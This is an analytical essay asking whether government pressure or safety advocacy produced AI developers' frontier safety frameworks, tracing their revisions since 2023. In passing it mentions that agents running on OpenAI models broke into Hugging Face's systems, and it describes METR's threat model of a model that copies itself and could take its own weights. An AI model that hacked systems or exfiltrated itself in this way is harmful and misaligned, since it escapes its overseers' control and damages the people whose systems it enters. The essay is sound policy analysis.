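# Did Regulation or Safety Advocacy Produce AI Developers' Safety Frameworks? What the Revisions Since 2025 Show

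## What frontier safety frameworks are and how a test of their origin works

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and which safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. The concept had been introduced in 2023 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025.

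No law required the first three companies that published safety frameworks to do so. The regulatory explanation is that they published because governments had acted or threatened to act, while the advocacy explanation is that safety researchers and staff, inside and outside the companies, persuaded them to. If the regulatory explanation is right, the companies had less reason to keep their frameworks unchanged after January 2025, when the US government revoked its executive order on AI. Whether later revisions can show which explanation is right depends on what the frameworks contain and what kind of evidence a revision provides.

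### What a framework contains

Frameworks deal with a narrow class of dangers. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For such dangers, a developer typically sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous capability that call for stated safeguards), describes how it will test for them, lists the safeguards and names the people who decide. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in only eight.

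In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the threshold OpenAI calls High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine could find then would not reach the threshold.

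OpenAI first has to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold. It runs automated tests, which for biological weapons cover five stages from the first idea to the release of the agent, and it sets in advance the scores that would indicate a problem. The tested version almost never refuses a request, since the aim is to learn what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out. OpenAI then sends a report on the tests to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies.

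OpenAI can still release a model that crosses the High threshold. It must protect the model against theft during development with security controls of a matching standard, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders get access. For misuse, it can try to show that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitoring would catch a malicious user in time, or that only trusted people can use the capability. Staff put the argument into a second report, with evidence of how well each safeguard works and an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise but have no vote. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes the oversight a little more loosely, writing that the group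 and the committee "may" review its determinations.

If the model had been able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, OpenAI would have classed it as Critical. Version 2 then calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

In November 2026 OpenAI determined that two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, met the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI released both models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

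The other two developers treat the novice similarly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic plans to maintain protections for models that could give such help, including automated filters, access controls for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and security controls. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (2025) refers to "low-resourced" actors who gain a substantially greater ability to cause a mass casualty event. It also added an early warning, an "alert threshold" that staff set below the dangerous level. A model that reaches this threshold triggers a response plan, which one or more corporate councils must approve.

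### The versions so far

All three companies expected from the start, or soon after, to revise their frameworks. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its versions. OpenAI (2023) dated its first version December 18, 2023, and labeled it a beta.

| Date | Developer | Version | In a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic | RSP 1.0 | First framework by any developer |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, beta | Four risk levels in four categories |
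| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | FSF 1.0 | First version |
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic | RSP 2.0 | Six months between evaluations instead of three |
| February 4, 2025 | Google DeepMind | FSF 2.0 | Covers misuse and models that undermine human control |
| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.1 | Added a weapons threshold; split the AI research threshold in two |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Two threshold levels in three categories |
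| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.2 | Amended a footnote on insider threats |
| By December 2025 | Google DeepMind | FSF 3.0 | Covers harmful manipulation |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.0 | Comprehensive rewrite |
| April 2 to May 26, 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.1 to 3.3 | Revised definitions; new rules on external review |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.4 | Same main components as 3.0 |

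OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but version 3 does not seem to have appeared by early December. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the new models on November 17, still follows version 2's three categories. Anthropic's latest version appears to be 3.4. METR's list puts Google DeepMind at version 3.0, but the list dates from December 2025 and so misses anything Google DeepMind has published since.

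Some developers also publish separate frameworks, called compliance documents, to meet legal duties. OpenAI (2026) issued one in May and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

### Three questions inside one

Whether regulation or advocacy "produced" the frameworks is three questions. The first is why the frameworks exist, when the companies could have published nothing. The second is why they took the form of thresholds that trigger safeguards, when the companies could have promised, for example, an insurance fund or a cap on the size of their models. The third is what determined how strict they are, including where the thresholds sit, how much protection crossing one requires, and what would allow a company to relax its own rules.

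An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Governments might frighten companies into publishing a framework while researchers decide its form. OpenAI presented its beta framework as one more way of meeting the voluntary commitments that it and other developers had announced with the White House in July 2023. In the next sentence, it credited other organizations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies. The first remark bears on why the document exists and the second on its form, but neither explains why OpenAI set its thresholds where it did. Both are also the company's own account of its influences, and companies have reasons to flatter governments and peers.

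There is better evidence about the frameworks' form, and it points to copying. OpenAI noted in version 2 of its framework that its two kinds of report, on capabilities and on safeguards, parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that a framework from Meta helped inform its criteria for which dangers to track. Copying fits the advocacy explanation if Anthropic's policy counts as the work of advocates, but it would fit equally well with companies under pressure from regulators using the most readily available template.

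Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The fact that a large developer still has one is therefore weak evidence that it would have kept one voluntarily. Changes to a framework's form or strictness after that date are informative only if they go beyond what the law requires.

### The logic of the test

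The test uses the same reasoning as a doctor who stops a drug suspected of causing a rash to see whether the rash clears. If the effect fades after the suspected cause is gone, that supports the suspicion, and if it persists, that counts against it.

With policies, the second half of this reasoning is much weaker than the first, because what creates a policy (its origin) can differ from what keeps it in place (its sustaining cause). For example, the U.S. Congress imposed a national 55-mile-per-hour speed limit at the start of 1974 to save fuel during the Arab oil embargo. The embargo ended that March, yet within a year Congress had made the limit permanent, and it lasted in some form until 1995. Traffic deaths had fallen by roughly a sixth in 1974, and supporters came to defend the limit as a safety measure. Someone who saw no oil shortage in 1990 and concluded that oil had nothing to do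 with the limit's origin would have been wrong.

The same could hold for a safety framework. A company might adopt one to head off regulation, then hire staff to run it, build its release process around it and advertise it to customers. The framework could then survive the end of the threat of regulation. Conversely, a framework that a company adopted because researchers persuaded it to might last only as long as governments are watching.

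An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that under the advocacy explanation, a company has a 20 percent chance of loosening its framework in the two years after government pressure falls, the same as if pressure had not fallen. Under the regulatory explanation, the chance is 80 percent if pressure also sustained the framework and 20 percent if it did not. The overall chance of loosening under the regulatory explanation is then 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that pressure sustained the framework.

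If *q* is 1, this comes to 80 percent, and a loosened framework is four times as likely on the regulatory explanation as on the advocacy one, which is fairly strong evidence. If *q* is one half, the ratio drops to 2.5. If *q* is one tenth, it is only 1.3, and the revisions are almost no evidence about origin. A framework that stays firm is also weaker evidence when *q* is low. It favors advocacy by four to one if *q* is 1, but by less than 1.1 to one if *q* is one tenth. Drawing a conclusion about origin from the revisions therefore requires an argument about what sustains a framework, and evidence on that is harder to find than a list of changes in wording.

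### Conditions for a fair test

Even with a high *q*, the test works only under three conditions.

The first is that the pressure really fell. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind face pressure from more than one government, and revoking one American order does not change the pressure from the others. Companies also respond to laws they expect, so pressure can continue after a measure is revoked. Similarly, the oil embargo behind the speed limit ended in 1974, but oil became expensive again at the end of the decade and stayed so until 1986, and Congress did not let states raise the limit on rural interstates until 1987. A change soon after the revocation may also have had another cause. Google DeepMind dated version 2.0 of its framework fifteen days after the revocation, and a company probably needs longer than that to draft and approve such a document, so the revocation is unlikely to have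 caused much of what changed in that version.

The second condition, that nothing else changed at the same time, is hard to meet in AI. OpenAI justified version 2 partly by saying that models would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm and that more laboratories were reaching the frontier. It rewrote the framework in 2026 after agents running on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after a new model neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Any of these developments could lead a company to tighten or loosen its rules without government involvement. Developers also copy one another's frameworks, so if one company relaxes a rule and a second follows its example, the second revision adds little independent evidence.

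The third condition is that the two explanations predict different things. Many revisions fit both, such as Anthropic's clarification in version 3.1 of what it meant by AI doubling the rate of progress. The larger problem is that each explanation can be adjusted to fit any outcome. If a framework loosens, supporters of the regulatory explanation can point to the lack of regulatory pressure, and supporters of the advocacy explanation can say that advocates lost influence inside the company. If the framework holds, the advocacy side can credit the company's convictions, and the regulatory side can say that companies expect regulation to return. Each side therefore has to state beforehand which revisions it would expect and, more usefully, which would count against it.

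## The regulatory explanation and what it predicts

A company that expects governments to regulate it has a reason to write its own rules first. It can then argue that it needs fewer outside rules, and it has some influence over the ones it gets. Nobody seems to have set out the regulatory explanation in full. Ministers claimed credit for the companies' policies, economists explained why firms in other industries regulate themselves, and critics of the AI companies argued that frameworks reduce the pressure for legislation. This section combines their claims, and the predictions for 2025 are inferences that none of them drew.

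### What governments asked for in 2023 and 2024

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists eight promises that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made to the Biden administration on July 21, 2023. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find faults (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help users recognize AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They would also study risks to society and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

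These promises do not amount to a framework because they contain no capability thresholds, no link between test results and safeguards, and no condition for halting development. They do name dangers that the frameworks later covered, such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The White House called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations." The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

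The next request came in September 2023, when Michelle Donelan, the UK's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Six companies, including the three with the earliest frameworks, answered on October 27, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas, and the UK government listed "responsible capability scaling" first.

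On the same day, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explained the phrase. A company would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The thresholds would be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. The company would also inform the authorities when a model crossed a threshold, and again before releasing it.

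This is effectively a framework with thresholds, but the UK government offered it as a point of reference and told companies that they did not have to adopt it. It had also collected the practices from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and it noted that several companies were already implementing capability scaling. The companies' answers were uneven, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues found that they fell short of the 42 practices in the UK paper. Google DeepMind answered the request in October 2023 but published no framework until the following May, so a company could satisfy the UK's request without writing one.

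Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, did create legal duties. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models, or intended to (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their model weights, the results of red-teaming, and any measures taken in response. Until the government set its own technical criteria, the duty covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

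These thresholds covered models according to the amount of computation that went into them, regardless of what they could do. The sections on testing and reporting did not require a company to hold back a model that did badly in tests. They did not require a framework either, although a company that had one would have found its report easier to write.

The order may have had more influence on which dangers the frameworks covered. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report on four dangers, which were help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. OpenAI's beta framework, published seven weeks after the order, tracked nearly the same ones: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. But OpenAI had already named its four when it announced its Preparedness team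 on October 26, four days before Biden signed the order, so it cannot have copied them from the published text. Officials and companies had, however, been discussing such dangers for months.

Governments first explicitly asked AI developers for safety frameworks with thresholds on May 21, 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and AGORA's database of AI laws and policies includes the full text (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards and explain how the company chose them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Companies could change their approach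 later if they published the change and their reasons.

Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Seoul pledge, and Google DeepMind had published its own on May 17, four days earlier. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, asks companies for frameworks "where they have not done so already." In it, OpenAI's head of global affairs cites the company's Preparedness Framework as an example of the practices that the commitments would spread. The pledge probably mattered more for other companies. By March 2025 METR had counted twelve companies with published policies, nine of which had published none before Seoul.

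The timing of the government texts supports the regulatory explanation to different degrees for the first three companies. Google DeepMind's framework fits best, since it appeared in the week before a summit where companies would be asked for one. OpenAI's came after both the UK paper and the executive order. Anthropic's came before any government had published a description of a framework, so if regulation influenced it, that was because Anthropic expected regulation.

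### Why a company would regulate itself

Economists have a theory about firms that act because they expect a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies cut pollution voluntarily because doing so can persuade the public that campaigning for stricter law is not worth the trouble.

A 1998 working paper by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett sets out the model in three stages. First, firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see the result and decide whether to spend time and money organizing and lobbying for a law, and firms lobby against them if they do. Finally, firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result. If *V* is the value of the voluntary cuts to consumers, *S* the value of the outcome they could get by lobbying, and *c* the cost of lobbying, consumers don't lobby when *V* ≥ *S* − *c*.

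Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose *S* is 100 and *c* is 40. Firms then have to offer measures worth 60 to prevent a campaign. If a change of government makes lobbying harder and *c* rises to 70, measures worth 30 are enough. At a cost of 100 or more, consumers would never lobby, and firms need offer nothing. At the other extreme, if lobbying costs only 5, firms would have to offer 95, and they may prefer to wait for the law. (In the actual model *S* also depends on *V*, because any law adds to what firms have already done.)

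So self-regulation should shrink as the threat of law recedes. It can also disappear when law becomes nearly certain, because companies can no longer prevent it.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on seventeen toxic chemicals that were unregulated in the United States at the time. Emissions fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. They measured the threat of regulation in each state by the share of residents who belonged to conservation groups. Because heavy pollution might lead people to join such groups, they used a statistical method that allows for influence in both directions. States with higher estimated membership had lower toxic releases. Emission rates also converged across states, except in Montana, where they did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues cautiously suggested that a 1987 federal rule requiring companies to disclose their releases had made regulation more likely almost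 everywhere else.

This is reasonable evidence that firms do more when the threat grows, but much weaker evidence that they would do less once it has passed, since the data cover a period of rising pressure. Economic conditions may also matter more than either law or voluntary action. The Society Pages, a sociology website, describes a study of regulated toxic releases in which Paul Stretesky and colleagues linked both criminal prosecutions and companies' self-monitoring to lower pollution. Neither had an effect once they controlled for GDP and the number of industrial facilities.

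An AI company can rewrite its safety framework whenever its leadership agrees, whereas Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms cannot reverse their voluntary pollution controls, for example because they have built a cleaner process into their factories. This makes a framework less reassuring to anyone considering a campaign for legislation, but it also lets the company retreat when the threat of regulation fades.

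Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, gives a fuller account of the motives. After a leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, a survey found that Americans trusted the chemical industry about as much as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power companies. The industry's trade association responded with the Responsible Care program and made compliance a condition of membership. A former president of the association called the program "the industry's franchise to operate." The program's aims included winning back public trust and preventing government intervention.

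Responsible Care covered a whole industry, and Maxwell and colleagues found that firms can prevent regulation in a wider range of cases when they coordinate. Anthropic acted alone in September 2023. A single company that restrains itself to prevent regulation of its industry carries the whole burden, while rivals that show no restraint share the benefit. Pre-emption therefore explains Anthropic's policy less well than it explains the general spread of frameworks.

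Lyon's article describes another motive that better fits a company acting alone. DuPont was the world's leading producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and its profit margins were low. In 1988 it offered to stop making them by 1999. Two years later governments amended the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone, to phase out production by 2000. DuPont, which led in substitutes, gained the most. It had shown regulators that a ban was affordable, and the ban hurt its competitors more than DuPont.

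An AI developer with a strong safety team could have similar reasons to publish a framework and then support laws that require one from everybody. It would keep its framework when the threat of law receded, since it could still use the framework to argue for such laws. This motive has as much to do with government as pre-emption does but predicts the opposite behavior, so evidence against pre-emption would not rule out every way regulation might have mattered.

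Lyon also pointed out that voluntary programs run by the U.S. government tend to appear when there is no serious threat of regulation. In 1993, the Clinton administration gave up on an energy tax and turned to voluntary programs. By this reasoning, the voluntary commitments the White House announced in July 2023 might show that the Biden administration could not get binding rules. The law firm DWT wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding requirements would take a while to pass. But the Biden administration followed the commitments with an executive order within about three months, whereas Clinton's voluntary programs replaced a measure that had already failed.

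### What ministers and critics claimed

Donelan claimed the companies' policies as a success, telling the House of Commons that the government had "secured" their publication before the summit (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). She added that she had been advocating responsible capability scaling, which she compared to a smoke alarm for AI developers. But securing publication is a smaller achievement than causing the policies to exist, and Anthropic had published its framework more than a month before the deadline.

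Some critics of the companies think the influence ran the other way. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy, wrote during the week of the summit that companies had started to publish scaling policies because they recognized that more power might demand more responsibility. In *Figuring on Biggering*, he warned governments against bringing the companies' framing of the problem into policy. He thinks developers see risk as a technical property of a model and overlook what happens when millions of people use it. He also argued that governments could not trust companies to scale responsibly by themselves.

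By 2024 other critics were linking frameworks directly to regulatory pressure. They argued that even a company interested only in profit would have reason to publish one, because it calms demands for regulation and gives lawmakers a draft that the company wrote. On this view, companies would abandon frameworks that conflicted with business. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes a prediction from July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient." She works with the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Her account also helps explain how a framework can be useful to a company even when laws pass. California, New York and the EU all built their requirements on the existing frameworks and left most of the substance to the companies.

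These arguments show what a company could gain from a framework, but not that any of the three companies published one for that reason. The critics cite no internal documents or testimony from the months when the companies were writing their frameworks. A company that sincerely wanted to limit the dangers would have gained the same political benefits.

### Anthropic's head start

The obvious objection to the regulatory explanation is that Anthropic published its policy on September 19, 2023, almost six weeks before Biden signed the executive order, so the order could not have caused the policy.

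Supporters of the regulatory explanation can reply that the order was no surprise. The summary in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that when the White House announced the voluntary promises on July 21, it also said it was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. DWT noted that the promises might become a framework for later government action. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had announced the summit in June. On September 8, U.S. senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop the most advanced models. By the time Anthropic's policy appeared, any large AI developer had good reason to expect rules.

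The official account dates the UK's request to September 2023 but doesn't give the day, so the request may have reached Anthropic before or after the company published its policy. Even if the request came first, a company would need more than a few days to write such a policy.

This reply shows that Anthropic could have acted in anticipation of regulation, but not that it did. It also doesn't explain the policy's form, because nothing the U.S. government had published or announced by then linked capability thresholds to safeguards. That idea came from METR, and the UK government described it only after Anthropic had adopted it.

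The reply also implies that if companies responded to an executive order before it existed, they should have responded to its end before it happened. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump won the election that November, so any loosening could have begun about two months before the revocation in January 2025. Google DeepMind's revision of February 4, 2025, is therefore possible evidence again, because it came three months after the election, which is long enough to change a document of that kind.

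### Predictions for 2025

The regulatory explanation predicts different things depending on which pressure moved the companies. That pressure could have been Executive Order 14110, the prospect of an act of Congress such as a licensing law, or law anywhere the companies do business, above all in the European Union, where the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

Pre-emption theory predicts that a company will keep a clause as long as it reduces the risk of regulation enough to justify the burden. Publishing a framework, listing dangers and naming a committee take little effort, and they are the parts that politicians notice. A pause commitment, protection of model weights against skilled thieves, and tests on a fixed schedule can all delay a product. If the threat of regulation shrinks, the theory predicts that companies will weaken these more burdensome clauses but keep the framework.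 Since openly deleting a safeguard could revive demands for regulation, a company might instead replace fixed numbers with its own judgment, or add a competitor clause, which lets it relax its safeguards because of what rivals do.

The version of the explanation that credits the federal order predicts narrower changes, because the order required little. Once it was gone, companies would have cut back on reporting test results to U.S. agencies and on testing for dangers that mattered mainly because the order listed them. The clearest candidate is persuasion, one of the four categories in OpenAI's beta framework. Pause commitments would not have changed, since the order never required them. Companies also had no federal legal text left to align their frameworks with. The promises of July 2023 remained, but they contain no thresholds.

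In the legislative version, the important date is the November 2024 election, which made Congress much less likely to pass a law regulating AI. If this version is right, companies should have begun to weaken their expensive clauses in early 2025 and gone further as the year passed without legislation. Here too, they had no legal text to follow.

The any-jurisdiction version predicts no general loosening, because revoking one American order left European law in place. Frameworks should have moved towards the EU Code of Practice. Companies could read drafts of the Code from November 2024, and the final version appeared in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began. The Code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess, so a company should have kept or added that category, whereas the federal-order version gives companies a reason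 to drop it. Any loosening should have affected only clauses that were stricter than the Code. Gallagher points out that the new laws require companies to follow the frameworks they publish, and a promise is riskier to make when a government can enforce it.

| Version | What should loosen | When | Legal text the rest should follow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order | Reporting to U.S. agencies; persuasion as a tracked danger | Revisions from spring 2025, or from the election if companies anticipated the revocation | None | Companies add manipulation or keep reporting unchanged |
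| Threat of federal legislation | Pause commitments, security standards, fixed test schedules | From early 2025, increasing during the year | None | Expensive clauses stay as strict as before |
| Law in any jurisdiction | Only clauses stricter than European law | Late 2024 to August 2025, as the Code took shape | EU Code of Practice | Companies weaken clauses that the Code requires |

Supporters of the regulatory explanation have to apply the same version of it to all three companies, because almost any revision would fit one version or another. If they cite the federal order to explain why one company dropped a category and European law to explain why another added it, they need an independent reason to think the companies cared about different governments.

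A 2025 revision that added an expensive safeguard with no existing or proposed law behind it would be evidence against all three versions. The legislative version can also be tested against 2026, when Washington's interest partly revived. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (NHPR, 2026) reports that the June 2026 order relies on companies' cooperation and rules out mandatory licensing. If the threat of law kept frameworks strict, such a weak threat should have tightened them very little.

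## The advocacy explanation and what it predicts

Researchers worried about catastrophic risks from AI came up with the idea of tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities and took it directly to AI companies. According to the advocacy explanation, frameworks exist because these researchers designed a policy that a company could adopt on its own, people inside the companies agreed with them, and each adoption made it harder for the next company to go without one. On this view, government attention alone would have produced something like the White House commitments of July 2023, which contained no capability thresholds.

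Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and the advocates themselves, who both have reasons to remember their influence generously.

### If-then commitments

The advocates' central idea was the if-then commitment, a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used the term in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) and asked the major AI companies to make such commitments promptly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes if-then commitments as a key part of the companies' frameworks.

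Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, helped METR develop the idea. In his example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the dangerous capability is advice good enough to give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model can give such advice, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting it. The developer must also store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the weights. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

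Nobody can test directly whether a model has this capability, because volunteers would have to build and release a weapon. Testers therefore usually give the model a strictly easier task, such as answering questions about biology. If it does worse than a person working without AI, it is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert adviser. A good score is much weaker evidence, because a model could answer every question and still be little help in a laboratory. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near.

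The advocates thought a promise to halt only if a danger appeared could win over people who disagreed about how likely the danger was. Suppose that an immediate halt would cost a company 100, and that one executive sees a 60 percent chance of a dangerous model within two years while another sees a 2 percent chance. The conditional promise has an expected cost of at most 60 to the first executive and 2 to the second, plus the cost of testing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes the same argument without numbers. But the argument also means that a skeptical company expects to give up little by signing, and may want to change the terms if a test does find a danger.

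### From METR to the three companies

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal on September 26, 2023. It asked developers to state which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections they relied on, how they would test for early warning signs, whether they were prepared to pause, and how others could check that they kept their word. One example was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Until society could shut such models down, a developer would need security good enough to stop anyone, including the model itself, from taking the weights.

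Anthropic had published its policy a week earlier, so the influence must have come through private conversations. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post, that he and METR developed and pitched the idea in 2023. Anthropic confirmed this in its announcement, thanking ARC Evals for originating the broader framework that "inspired our approach" and for its expertise on testing autonomous capabilities.

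This is the best evidence for the advocacy explanation, because Anthropic named its source on the day it published, long before anyone was arguing about who deserved credit. But Anthropic was probably the easiest large developer to persuade. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety, and Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The advocates' success there is therefore weak evidence that they could have persuaded a company that didn't already agree with them.

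OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the if-then structure to different degrees. OpenAI's beta framework barred the company from releasing a model whose risk was still High after safeguards, and from continuing to develop one whose risk was still Critical. Google DeepMind defined dangerous capability levels but, as Karnofsky pointed out in his Carnegie primer, did not say which safeguards each level required. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind could pause or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. Google DeepMind published last and made the vaguest promise, which would make sense if the advocates had less influence there, but also if the company mainly wanted something to show at the Seoul summit.

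OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, states that the company's approach "draws on the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies first introduced by METR." It also names industry practice, two sets of technical standards and frontier safety laws as influences. OpenAI wrote the document to comply with Californian and European law, but METR's proposal helps explain its contents. The acknowledgement is weaker evidence about what shaped OpenAI's first framework in 2023, because OpenAI made it more than two years later and did not say when or how the proposal had reached the company.

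### Anthropic's theory of change

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it set out the original four-part "theory of change," its account of how one company's policy was supposed to make AI safer.

The first was an "internal forcing function," a way for Anthropic to put pressure on itself. If the company couldn't launch or train a new model without certain safeguards, everyone there would need those safeguards, not only the safety teams. Karnofsky gives the example of the filters that block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and make sure that partners selling the model ran the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and many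 were busy. A published commitment let safety staff point to a goal that the leadership had already endorsed. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick.

Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top," in which other companies would introduce similar policies and compete to improve them. The policies might then become industry standards or inform laws.

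Third, Anthropic hoped to create more consensus about the risks. If one of its models reached an important threshold, such as the ability to help someone produce a biological weapon from start to finish, Anthropic would introduce the safeguards itself. It would then use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act too.

The last part was preparation for joint action with governments. Anthropic expected that some later safeguards, such as making models highly resistant to misuse by states, would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It hoped that by the time models were capable enough to need these safeguards, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help.

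Anthropic wrote this account two and a half years after the fact, but its 2023 announcement already contains the first two parts. Anthropic wrote that having to meet safety requirements before training more powerful models would give it a direct incentive to solve safety problems, and that it hoped for a race to the top. The announcement mentions policymakers only as people who might find the policy useful. Evidence of the plan for joint action therefore comes more from later recollection. However, METR's proposal, published the following week, described voluntary policies as practice for regulation and international enforcement.

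In the same 2026 post, Anthropic counts the race to the top as a success, though it concludes that its hopes for consensus and government action mostly did not work out. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Governments had also begun pressing companies on safety by then, so the timing fits a race to the top and government pressure equally well.

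### Why the advocates wanted regulation

METR credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the thinking behind these policies. In October 2023, while explaining how he thought they related to regulation, he argued that developers were not prepared to work with very powerful AI and would have to pause development at some point if their protective measures didn't improve. He thought a very good policy could greatly reduce the risk, perhaps tenfold, because it would make protective work urgent and make a pause more likely if that work fell behind.

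Christiano did not consider the policies a substitute for regulation. Even a tenfold cut in risk would leave a lot of it, some companies would probably never adopt a policy, and those that did would have too little oversight. He also thought the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer.

Christiano nevertheless expected voluntary policies to make good regulation more likely. He thought regulators could use existing practice to design and justify a rule, and that companies would already have developed procedures and experience that a regulator would need. The policies would also help establish that serious precautions can be necessary. He would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

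In the economic model of Maxwell and colleagues, by contrast, voluntary measures reduce the demand for law. The disagreement is about whether a framework changes the cost of getting a law passed. Suppose again that a law is worth 100 to campaigners and costs 40 to win, so voluntary measures worth 60 are enough to prevent a campaign. Christiano in effect claims that publishing a framework lowers that cost. If it falls to 20, campaigners can expect to gain 80 from lobbying, and measures worth 60 are no longer enough to prevent a campaign.

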